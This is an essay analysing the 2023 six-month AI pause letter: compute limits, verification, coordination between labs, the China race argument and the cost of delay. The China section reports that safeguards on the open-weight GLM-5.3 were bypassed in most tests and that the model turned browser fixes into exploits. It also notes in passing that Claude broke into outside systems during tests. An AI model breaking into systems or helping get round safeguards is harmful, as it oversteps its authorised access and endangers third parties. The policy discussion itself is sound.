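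| Time since the limit began | What a run at the limit is worth, by the methods of March 2023 | Compute needed to match GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 6 months | 4.9 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| 1 year | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 7.2 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^23 |

A laboratory could have obeyed this limit and still trained a model slightly better than GPT-4 in September 2023. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Six months of improvement within the limit would have added 0.15, the same gain as using 2.4 times as much compute. After two years the gain would be about 0.6, which would take a permitted model past GPT-4.5. Such improvement is therefore a minor problem for a six-month pause but a serious one for a long ban, under which regulators would have to keep tightening the limit.

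The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, and their range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year, or about sevenfold in six months. The example also assumes that methods would improve as quickly during a pause as without one. In *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expected a pause to slow that improvement very slightly, because developers would have fewer large models on which to test new ideas.

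In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, though these models were far more capable. Kaplan gave only a ceiling, so it is unclear whether any of them would have stayed within a limit set at GPT-4's level.

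Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models if regulators relied on it alone. Since June 2026 the company has proposed 10^25, about half the estimate for GPT-4, IT之家 reported. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had already objected that 10^25 would burden smaller developers. He said it was about a hundred times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure shows a much smaller gap for most of Anthropic's models, though it doesn't rule out a few very large ones. Others now prefer to measure how well a model predicts text, which Mowshowitz (2026) called a good candidate in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

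### Checking that a laboratory had stopped

Large training runs are easier to police than anything else a pause might have covered. Mowshowitz pointed out that they are slow and expensive, and need expertise, good data and a lot of specialised equipment. A rogue group could do the other work fairly easily, such as building new software on top of GPT-4 or modifying Llama, whose files had already spread beyond Meta's control.

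No agency had inspectors in the laboratories in 2023, so to know whether companies had paused, the public would have depended on company announcements and on employees or suppliers who knew what the chips were being used for. Companies also had a reason to keep inspectors out, because they treat their compute figures as trade secrets. McCandlish conceded in 2026 that publishing Anthropic's figures hurt the company competitively.

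Anthropic has since made a plan that would answer part of this objection. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how evaluators from several outside organisations will work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A similar arrangement could have checked a six-month pause at a few willing companies, but it would not have covered a laboratory that refused to take part or that nobody knew about.

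More efficient training makes hidden laboratories a bigger worry. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news Kaplan disclosed "really bad" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to train something dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether it would be enough depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic's model Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods have since become three times as efficient, a copycat would still need 10^26 operations.

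The AI researcher Nora Belrose had raised related problems in a September 2023 debate about pausing AI, which Alexander summarised. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to rent hardware in countries outside the pause, and enforcement to get harder as hardware became cheaper and smaller. These problems grow over years, so they are a much stronger objection to Yudkowsky's indefinite shutdown than to a six-month pause.

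### Whether rivals would agree

Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun of Meta argued against the letter in an online conversation in April 2023. In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, Ng said that asking laboratories to slow down was impractical while companies and countries were competing to build the technology. He said the only thing worse would be a pause imposed by law, which would be "really terrible innovation policy". He did not want governments to slow a technology they did not fully understand.

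Neither LeCun nor Ng argued from libertarian principle, though anyone who distrusts government could use the same dilemma. LeCun was "all for regulating products", as governments do with drugs, cars and aircraft, and objected only to regulating research and development. Ng wanted more safety research, auditing and public funding, all of which were also on FLI's list.

LeCun called a delay in research "a new wave of obscurantism" and recalled that the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press and become an intellectual backwater. The comparison is weak, because Ottoman Turks went without printed books in their own language for more than two centuries, while the proposed pause was for six months. His distinction between products and research is not a clear objection to FLI's proposal either. He said that OpenAI's work on its GPT models was product development, so by his account the pause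 would have delayed products more than science. He and FLI still disagreed about when to intervene, since LeCun would stop a product once a small trial had shown real harm, whereas FLI wanted to stop training before there was a model to test.

Ng also rejected FLI's comparison with the Asilomar conference. Biologists in the 1970s had reason to fear that a new virus would escape, and no government can switch off a virus, but a government can order a company to shut down its servers. An order like that works only if the model stays on the company's servers, and copies of Llama were already outside Meta's.

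FLI was more hopeful than Ng about an agreement. It believed that laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure from competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Such a commitment could work if each laboratory most wants a joint pause, since each then needs only a credible sign that the others will stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If each would most like to keep training while the others stop, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and promises without inspection and penalties will probably fail.

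The evidence from spring 2023 supported Ng. Fortune (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, agreed with FLI that AI needed regulation but did not endorse a moratorium. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". By 2026, however, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for coordination to slow frontier AI development, so laboratories' positions could change.

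Mowshowitz thought it odd to oppose a call for cooperation on the grounds that nobody would cooperate. By his count, an agreement needed at most four signatures. He argued that the biggest barrier to coordination is often doubt that others will join in. If laboratories made one modest agreement and kept it, more demanding agreements would be easier to reach later. He therefore wanted them to start even though it seemed too early, because if they waited until it no longer did, they would be too late.

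Mowshowitz was less convincing about government. He wrote that nobody was suggesting political enforcement of this first step, but the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. They did not agree, so Ng's warning about a compulsory pause was a fair reply to the letter. Mowshowitz admitted that lasting enforcement by the state would do great harm, and that he had no idea how to avoid it.

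He also dismissed as "simply false" a claim that companies could not legally agree to pause. Company directors are free to turn down a dangerous project, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so the laboratories might have wanted some assurance from regulators before signing.

### Too short to matter, too costly to bear

*Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023) argues that a pause would slow down valuable innovations and do little good, because six months is a tiny part of the decades it will take to reach AGI. In his conversation with LeCun, Ng supposed that reaching AGI might take fifty years, and asked how a six-month pause would help with the other forty-nine and a half.

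These complaints are in tension. If six months is too short to make much difference to a fifty-year project, the pause would hardly delay the benefits either. Ng can partly reconcile the two, because he expected the benefits to come before the dangers. In his view, teachers and doctors could use a better model straight away, while the problem of controlling AGI could wait. Even so, the harm from the delay would have been modest, since the pause would have held up only the step from GPT-4 to its successor.

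A six-month pause might have delayed the next large training runs by less than six months. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Alexander later wrote that most people expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big run. Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who foresaw terrible damage to progress had misunderstood the proposal or the state of the field, or was lying, unless Mowshowitz himself had badly misunderstood one of these.

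Ng's other complaint depends on his fifty-year timetable, because six months is one percent of fifty years but ten percent of five. LeCun compared early safety work to designing seat belts before the invention of the car, and he was sure that larger language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence. Progress since then, including the near-perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, makes a fifty-year timetable much harder to defend.

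Mowshowitz agreed that the pause would do little by itself, but valued it for the precedent and for the time to prepare. He gave the example of GPT-4, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had tested before its release to see whether it might pose an existential threat. ARC had tested a substantially weaker version than the final one, and its test had not covered plug-ins, which let the model use other software and which OpenAI added less than two weeks after the release. Mowshowitz thought that a much better test would cost a tiny fraction of what training cost, but that laboratories needed time to design and agree on one.

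The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why FLI wanted six months and not six weeks or six years. Mowshowitz answered that nobody could accomplish anything in six weeks and nobody would accept six years. This defends six months as a compromise, but the compromise had few supporters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the September 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander concluded that people had signed to show support for other positions, some of them much stricter.

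### A sudden jump and a sharper race

Some people who feared AI thought a pause might make it more dangerous. They worried, among other things, about hardware overhang and the sudden jump in capabilities that could follow a halt. Alexander preferred gradual progress because it lets researchers find faults in relatively simple systems before they face much stronger ones.

The jump after a six-month pause would have been small. If chips double in performance per dollar every two years, six months adds about 19 percent. Better methods multiply effective compute by another 2.4, and if companies also doubled their stock of chips, the first model after the pause would have had about six times the effective compute of one trained just before it. By comparison, training GPT-4 took roughly sixty times as many operations as training GPT-3, for which OpenAI reported about 3 × 10^23. Mowshowitz also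 considered overhang a serious concern for long pauses but not for this one.

Matthew Barnett, who studies the future of AI, described how a longer ban could go wrong, according to a reader's comment on an essay in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI. In this account, progress normally stays gradual because companies cannot multiply the size of their training runs by a million in a short time. Hardware accumulated over years of a ban might remove that limit, and a war could then end the ban suddenly. Fear of the resulting jump would also give people a reason to extend the ban, which would make the eventual jump bigger.

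Barnett was sympathetic to slowing down but worried about a pause that affected only one company, because OpenAI might be the only laboratory able to train a model beyond GPT-4 within six months. If OpenAI stopped, others could use the time to build models as large as GPT-4, and OpenAI might then attempt a larger run than it had planned in order to get ahead again. Barnett added that a laboratory with a comfortable lead can slow down when danger approaches, whereas several laboratories running close together cannot.

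This objection conflicts with the claim that rivals would never agree. If only one laboratory could have broken the pause, there was hardly anyone to coordinate, but that laboratory would have borne the whole burden. FLI replied that six months was not long enough for others to catch up. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI was ahead in what mattered for the long term, and thought that a lead that six months could destroy "wasn't worth much". He also noted that Barnett's argument depends on the leader using its lead to slow down at the right moment.

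The Planned Obsolescence essay favored having outsiders audit each new generation of models for dangerous abilities, and saving the long pause for when the next model could make humans obsolete. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that a pause in 2023 would be a false alarm and would weaken later warnings. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expected early practice to help. Nobody has been able to test either prediction, because the laboratories never paused.

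Alexander called the alternative a "surgical pause". The idea is that alignment researchers learn more from advanced models, so the leaders should stop just before building the first dangerous one, for almost as long as their lead over less careful rivals. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. The plan requires the leaders to know how close they are to danger and how far ahead of China, and Alexander admitted that they might know neither.

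## Whether a pause would help China

A surgical pause works only if America leads China by a known margin, and many critics rejected the letter mainly to protect that lead. They expected American companies to stop, Chinese companies to carry on and the gap to close. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called this "burning timeline in a race". The argument also persuaded people with no free-market leanings, since it doesn't depend on any view about the size of government.

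### The critics' versions

Bill Ackman made the argument on Twitter the week the letter appeared, writing that a six-month shutdown would give "the bad guys six more months to catch up". Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says* also quotes his comparison with the Manhattan Project. He thought it would have been a mistake to delay that project and "let the Nazis catch up".

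Eric Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review on 6 April that he opposed a pause because "it will simply benefit China". But he shared much of FLI's alarm, saying that concerns about AI "could be understated" because large models develop behaviour that nobody understands (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He also feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies release products without knowing what they are doing. He wanted the industry to meet as soon as possible to agree on guardrails, and thought any government response would be clumsy.

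Schmidt's position is consistent, since a one-sided halt can make a grave danger worse. But fear of China is one of the pressures driving a race to the bottom, and guardrails agreed among American companies would not remove that fear.

Cowen asked why Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He hoped that AI would extend American dominance "just a bit more". He saw no prospect of international cooperation, given that governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. Bailey thought China was unlikely to accept a moratorium, and wrote that safe development was "surely" more likely in American and European laboratories than under authoritarian regimes.

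Thierer, Orrell and Meserole warned in their AEI essay that a "unilateral halt" might erode the advantages of liberal democracies. They recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme. They concluded that "good actors with AI" would be needed to block bad ones.

Marc Andreessen described how well the argument worked in Washington. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reported in July that Andreessen said he could have two conversations about AI with the same policymaker. In one, the government wanted to damage the technology companies. Once he mentioned China, the policymaker wanted those companies to succeed and "beat the Chinese". The argument was therefore useful to an investor in American technology, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to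 think it false.

In full, the case against the pause has four premises:

1. China would not join.
2. Chinese laboratories could use the six months to catch up.
3. An American lead makes the world safer.
4. Whoever builds advanced AI first gains lasting dominance.

Few of the critics stated all four claims, and not all of them needed the last. Someone who wants America to stay ahead for the next few years does not have to claim that its lead would bring lasting dominance. But if the lead is worth less, it also matters less if a pause shortens it.

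### Whether China would have joined

The letter does not mention China. It asks for a pause that includes "all key actors" and, failing that, asks "governments", in the plural, to step in. AEI's phrase "unilateral halt" therefore misdescribes the request, though the halt might have been unilateral in practice. One commenter on *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the plural and hoped that the leading signatories were contacting Chinese laboratories and the United Nations.

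Later campaigners were more explicit that a pause should include China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. The objection to America stopping alone does not apply to that proposal, but critics could still object that China would refuse or cheat.

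Cowen's examples of failed cooperation show that agreement would have been hard, but rivals have reached agreements in worse conditions. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles and missile defences while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. The convention banning biological weapons opened for signature the same year, but the Soviet Union went on to violate it. Satellites could count missile silos, whereas the biological convention had no inspectors and germ laboratories are easy to hide. Large training runs are harder to detect than silos but easier than germ laboratories, since they need thousands of chips in one place, though from outside they look much like other computing.

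The Soviet case also offers little support for the idea that the side that cheats on an agreement wins. The United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme, and the secret Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. Its best-known victims were the more than sixty Soviet citizens who died when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

China also had reasons for caution. Another commenter on the forum pointed out that an AI beyond anyone's control would end any hope of a Chinese century. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The regulator was at least as worried about forbidden political content as about accidents, but a government that put speed above everything else would hardly have proposed such rules.

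The letter asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no Chinese laboratory had reached that level, so China's participation would have mattered less than both sides assumed. A Chinese company could have signed the letter, complied with it and spent the six months catching up with GPT-4. A limit based on training compute would have left it even more room, since a model can outperform GPT-4 with less compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, scores well above GPT-4 in data from the research group Epoch AI, although its developer used only about a fifth as much compute. The United States could therefore have lost some of its lead even if everyone had obeyed the pause.

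### How much of the lead six months would cost

Chinese companies were behind in spring 2023. Baidu, the search company, introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The launch disappointed investors, and Baidu lost $3 billion in market value, Prakash reported. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, admitted the product was not perfect and said he was launching it "because the market demands it".

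American policy was also holding China back. In October 2022 the US government had barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips without a licence. Chinese laboratories therefore had trouble getting the best chips, but Nvidia, the main supplier, designed weaker versions that it could still sell there.

The Future of Life Institute answered the worry about rivals by saying that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, asked what would have happened if Germany had built the bomb and America had not. The newsletter's author saw no possibility that China could gain an edge over the West in six months.

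This answers the claim that China would draw level, but a pause could shorten the lead without ending it. Suppose American laboratories are 12 months ahead and stop their largest training runs for 6 months, while Chinese laboratories continue at the Americans' normal pace. Suppose also that half of American progress comes from work that the halt would not touch, such as better methods and improvements to finished models. The Americans then make 3 months' worth of progress during the halt and the Chinese make 6, which leaves a lead of 9 months. In general:

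lead afterwards = lead before − (p − s) × length of the halt

Here s is the share of normal American progress that continues during the halt, and p is the Chinese pace as a multiple of the normal American pace. The table changes one number at a time from the example in its top row.

| Lead before (months) | Halt (months) | American progress that continues (s) | Chinese pace (p) | Lead afterwards (months) |
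|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | half | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | half | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 24 | half | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | none | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | three-quarters | 1 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 6 | half | 1.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | half | 0.75 | 10.5 |

Each extra month of initial lead adds a month to the final lead, and with the example's other numbers, each extra month of halt shortens it by half a month. A halt would therefore have to last two years to erase a 12-month lead. This makes the China argument much stronger against Yudkowsky's indefinite shutdown, if China did not take part, than against the letter's six-month pause.

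The numbers for 2023 are guesses, but later data give some idea of the lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The same pause would have cut a seven-month lead to four. On these figures, FLI was right that China would not have caught up, though Schmidt was right that it would have gained ground.

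The loss could also have been smaller because OpenAI had no GPT-5 training run under way to interrupt, and because American companies went on buying chips, which would have helped them recover some of the lost ground when training resumed. Opponents who warned of a hardware overhang, in which the paused laboratories would leap forward afterwards, cannot also claim that those laboratories would have lost the full six months for good.

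The pace of Chinese companies during a pause is the hardest number to estimate. They might have sped up if they saw a chance to take the lead or attracted engineers and customers from American rivals. They might also have slowed down, because they learn so much from American models.

### Whether an American lead is safer

Bailey gave no evidence for his "surely". Andreessen did give a reason, saying that China's leaders see AI as a way to control their population and want to sell the same tools to other governments. He mentioned AI security cameras, which Chinese companies were among the best in the world at making, and the 5G networks that many countries were building with Chinese equipment.

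This is a reason to fear what a government might do with AI that works as intended. The Future of Life Institute was also worried about AI that doesn't work as intended, and the nationality of the laboratory matters less to that risk. It wrote that "nobody 'wins'" by developing systems that are extremely powerful, unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable. Cowen's "more Chinese" alignment problem would differ from the American one if Chinese developers were more careless or gave their systems worse goals, but it would be the same problem if no developer anywhere could control such a system.

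Geoffrey Miller, who signed the letter, rejected the idea that America was the safe party. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's post, he wrote that a country with 4 percent of the world's population was imposing an existential risk on the other 96 percent without their consent. He had taught online courses for a university in Shenzhen and imagined his students there would be appalled. He wrote that Americans had used the same excuse for the atomic bomb in the 1940s and the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, and that both times "we were the bad actor" and other countries were "nowhere close".

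Miller is right about the German atomic bomb, and this weakens Ackman's comparison. Germany had given up any serious attempt to build a bomb in 1942, and it surrendered about ten weeks before the first American test in July 1945, so a six-month delay would not have let the Nazis catch up. But the Americans who began the project did not know how little the Germans had achieved, and they had good reason not to assume that Germany would fail. Miller is wrong about the hydrogen bomb, because the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the United States. Together, the two cases suggest that a country in a race judges its rival badly, and may either overestimate or underestimate it.

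Neither bomb closely resembles what FLI feared. The physicists at Los Alamos wanted a weapon that exploded when someone set it off, and they built one. A country gains much less from finishing first if it may not be able to control what it has built.

Events in 2026 gave Bailey some support. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. In simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others have confirmed the model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser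 into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Part of the problem is that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the trained model, run it on their own machines and remove its protections. American companies publish such models too, including Meta in 2023 and Amazon in December 2026. But the leading Chinese laboratories have more consistently released their best models this way, so for now an American lead keeps the most capable systems behind company safeguards for longer. This difference reflects business strategy, which companies in either country could change.

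Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, also reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open-weight models. And careful laboratories have accidents, as Anthropic did when Claude broke into outside systems during tests. Bailey's premise is plausible for misuse by criminals and authoritarian governments, but it is much weaker for loss of control, which was FLI's larger fear.

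### Whether being first means staying first

How much a delay of a few months matters depends on what the winner of the race gains. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argued that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but his descendants gained no lasting dominance from it, and every developed country now has electricity. He said that the inventors of cars and computers also got rich, but other countries copied them and the balance of power hardly changed.

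Alexander thought a country two years behind in AI would still have AI, though somewhat worse. He compared AI to the stealth bomber, since a country without one still has planes that are slightly easier to detect. He granted that nuclear weapons were an exception, because a country either has them or does not.

The exception is a fast takeoff, like the "foom" that Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated, which could turn a six-month lead into a lead of centuries overnight. Alexander was sceptical that this could happen while computing power was the limiting resource. But he thought that if it did, nobody would have time to correct the system between versions, and the leading country would probably lose control of it. He therefore told those who dismissed the danger of AI but insisted on beating China that a short delay would do little harm if AI was an ordinary technology, and that if AI was powerful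 enough for six months to decide the future, its safety was the most urgent problem there is.

The dilemma is a problem for anyone who calls AI both harmless and decisive, but not for Schmidt, who took the danger seriously. *AI Race*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, cites the pause letter and claims, contrary to Alexander, that even very short gaps in capability can have long-term consequences. It also describes the race as having no clear endpoint, which makes the claim harder to believe, because a country that falls behind in such a race can usually catch up later. The claim needs a reason why an early advantage would grow, such as better AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI.

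Alexander's two cases leave out a good deal between them. A lead of a few months can be valuable without any takeoff, as in computer security. Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, was available to attackers about five months later. That lead was valuable because of how Anthropic used it, but it did not give anyone lasting dominance.

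Even the atomic bomb, the best example of a technology that rewarded the country that built it first, gave the United States a monopoly for only four years. The critics' premises that China could catch up quickly and that the leader in AI would dominate also weaken each other. If China can erase a large lead in six months, leads in AI are short-lived, and there is less to gain from protecting one.

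### The gap since 2023

The laboratories did not pause, and the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed anyway. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's annual AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart in performance. This percentage is hard to interpret because a small difference in score may take a long time to make up. Other researchers have measured the gap in time, by estimating how long ago the leading models performed as well as the trailing ones do now.

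| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, computer security | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

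The security figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the last comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

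Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not China with America, though the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones American. He counted only publicly available models, so he may have understated the lead of laboratories that keep stronger systems private. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be more accurate. By that study's measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which is evidence against steady Chinese gains.

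America lost much of its lead over China without a pause, but this doesn't settle whether the critics were right. It could suggest that China didn't need a pause to catch up, or that the lead was too thin to survive one. The effect of a pause is the difference between today's gap and the gap if the laboratories had stopped, and nobody can observe the second. That effect depends largely on how China caught up.

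If Chinese laboratories work independently, a pause that set America back three months in 2023 would still have it three months behind where it would otherwise be, and by Raschka's measure Kimi would now be level with the best American models. If they mostly copy, the gap is roughly the time it takes to copy a new model, however advanced the leader is, and a pause in 2023 would have had almost no effect on the gap by 2026. During the pause itself, they would have had nothing better than GPT-4 to copy.

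Governments and companies now disagree about which picture is closer to the truth. Their dispute concerns distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. They published in November 2024, two months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

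An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. If the official is right, an American pause would have slowed China too, which weakens Schmidt's argument, though Chinese laboratories could have kept more of their pace if the other two are right. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power.

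The United States still has far more computing power than China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Alexander later argued that this advantage matters much more than safety rules do. According to a critic's summary in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he thought such rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, while decisions about chip exports could move the American advantage in compute between 30-fold and 1.7-fold. A six-month halt would set American developers back more than the rules he had in mind, but the comparison suggests that anyone worried chiefly about China should focus first on chip exports.

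The China argument is stronger in December 2026 than it was when Schmidt and Ackman made it. With a lead of three months and the other numbers from the first example, a six-month American halt would eliminate the lead. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* goes further, arguing that a pause now comes too late because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. No agreement can recall a model that people have downloaded. A pause could still affect future models, but with such a small lead, America would have much more reason to insist that China stop too.

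## What a delay would cost

Even if China had agreed to stop too, a pause might have delayed any benefits of the next AI systems for everyone. Pro-progress writers cared most about this delay. Neither FLI's letter nor the replies that cited lost benefits estimated how large the loss would be.

### The benefits the critics had in mind

In his essay for Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis asked how the previous three years would have gone if a pause in the late 2010s had halted research into mRNA, the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna COVID vaccines. He also wondered whether a 1930s pause on atomic research might have prolonged the Pacific war into 1946.

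The vaccine comparison shows how a delay that looks harmless can turn out to be harmful. In 2018 nobody knew that the world would need mRNA vaccines two years later. But Pethokoukis chose his example with hindsight, and someone who suspects that gain-of-function research started the pandemic could use the same three years to argue for a pause. Governments also held the vaccines back until their makers had shown that they were safe. Moderna designed its vaccine in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. That requirement applied to a finished product, though, and the research was allowed to continue.

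Pethokoukis hoped above all that AI would end the "Long Stagnation", his name for the productivity slump. He wanted faster growth to make the country "wealthier, healthier, and more resilient". If AI added one percentage point to annual growth and a pause delayed that boost by six months, output would be about half a percent lower in each year the boost lasted. For an economy the size of America's in 2023, that is close to $140 billion a year.

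Castro gave Pethokoukis three objections to the letter. He expected China to carry on developing AI, he saw no reason why work on AI's risks could not proceed alongside developing it, and he said a slowdown would delay the use of AI in health care, education and other fields. He called this delay the slowdown's "biggest impact". In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, a statement issued on 29 March 2023, Castro wrote that the risk for most people is that AI will arrive too late. The benefits he had in mind were better medical care, progress on climate change, and fewer injuries at work and on the roads.

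The AEI essay gave more detail on medicine. Its authors' commission had heard researchers at the Cleveland Clinic describe how AI could detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early and help find treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The essay warned that a pause might delay or prevent these advances. It made a similar case for energy, where AI was already making nuclear reactors more efficient and might one day control fusion reactors.

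### Why people overlook the cost of waiting

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of what someone gives up by making it. If a cure arrives in 2032 when it could have arrived in 2031, the people who die in between are victims of the delay. Nobody can say which of them the cure would have saved, and most of their families will never suspect that an earlier cure was possible. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made this point in 1850, when he contrasted a policy's visible effects with its unseen ones.

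Politics makes the problem worse. A regulator who approves a harmful drug can expect hearings and angry families, but one who delays a good drug rarely hears from the people it would have helped. Castro expected the same with self-driving vehicles, since policymakers fear headlines about crashes even if the vehicles reduce total deaths. He thought policymakers would remain hesitant until they also feared headlines about "the opportunity cost of delayed deployment". Mowshowitz, writing on TheZvi, saw a similar pattern in American agencies that regulate medicines and nuclear power.

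But the benefits of preventing a disaster are just as hard to see. If a pause had averted a catastrophe, nobody could have named the people it saved, and critics would have pointed to the lost growth. AI companies notice lost revenue at once and can pay lobbyists to complain about it. So it is unclear whether politicians would give too much or too little weight to AI's dangers.

One question in the letter was whether society should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". The economist Adam Ozimek objected to halting technology to protect jobs. The usual economic argument is that new machines displace some workers but make goods cheaper, raise incomes and create other work, so a halt protects some people's jobs at the expense of everyone else. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter would be "quite a terrible proposal" if it were mostly about jobs, but he believed it was about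 something else and wished FLI had kept the two subjects apart.

In *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, a set of slides about the letter, the University of Toronto economist Goldfarb called this the "wrong question". Goldfarb asked instead whether people could find fulfilling ways to spend their time if robots took their jobs, and whether society could distribute income fairly. A six-month halt would not settle either question. Goldfarb also left open whether AI would raise productivity much, which Pethokoukis had been counting on. One slide quoted an argument that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

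### How much depended on the next model

FLI had an answer to the charge that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits. The letter promised a long "AI summer" in which society would "reap the rewards" of the systems it already had. Hospitals, schools and companies could keep adopting GPT-4 during the pause, so it would put at risk only the benefits that needed a more powerful model.

The pause would not have affected most of the examples from the Cleveland Clinic. Software that finds tumours or signs of a stroke in a scan is specialised, and training it takes far less computing power than training GPT-4. The same is true of programs that predict the shapes of proteins, help to run reactors or steer cars, so the pause would not have affected those either. New treatments for Alzheimer's are a better example for the critics, because a more capable general model might help scientists find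 them.

Castro's account of why AI spreads slowly also weakens his complaint about the pause. He said that health care, education and transport stood to gain the most from AI but might be the slowest to change, partly because governments regulate them heavily. His example was a law that allows only humans to write prescriptions. Where such a law prevents doctors from using software they already have, getting a better model six months earlier would make little difference.

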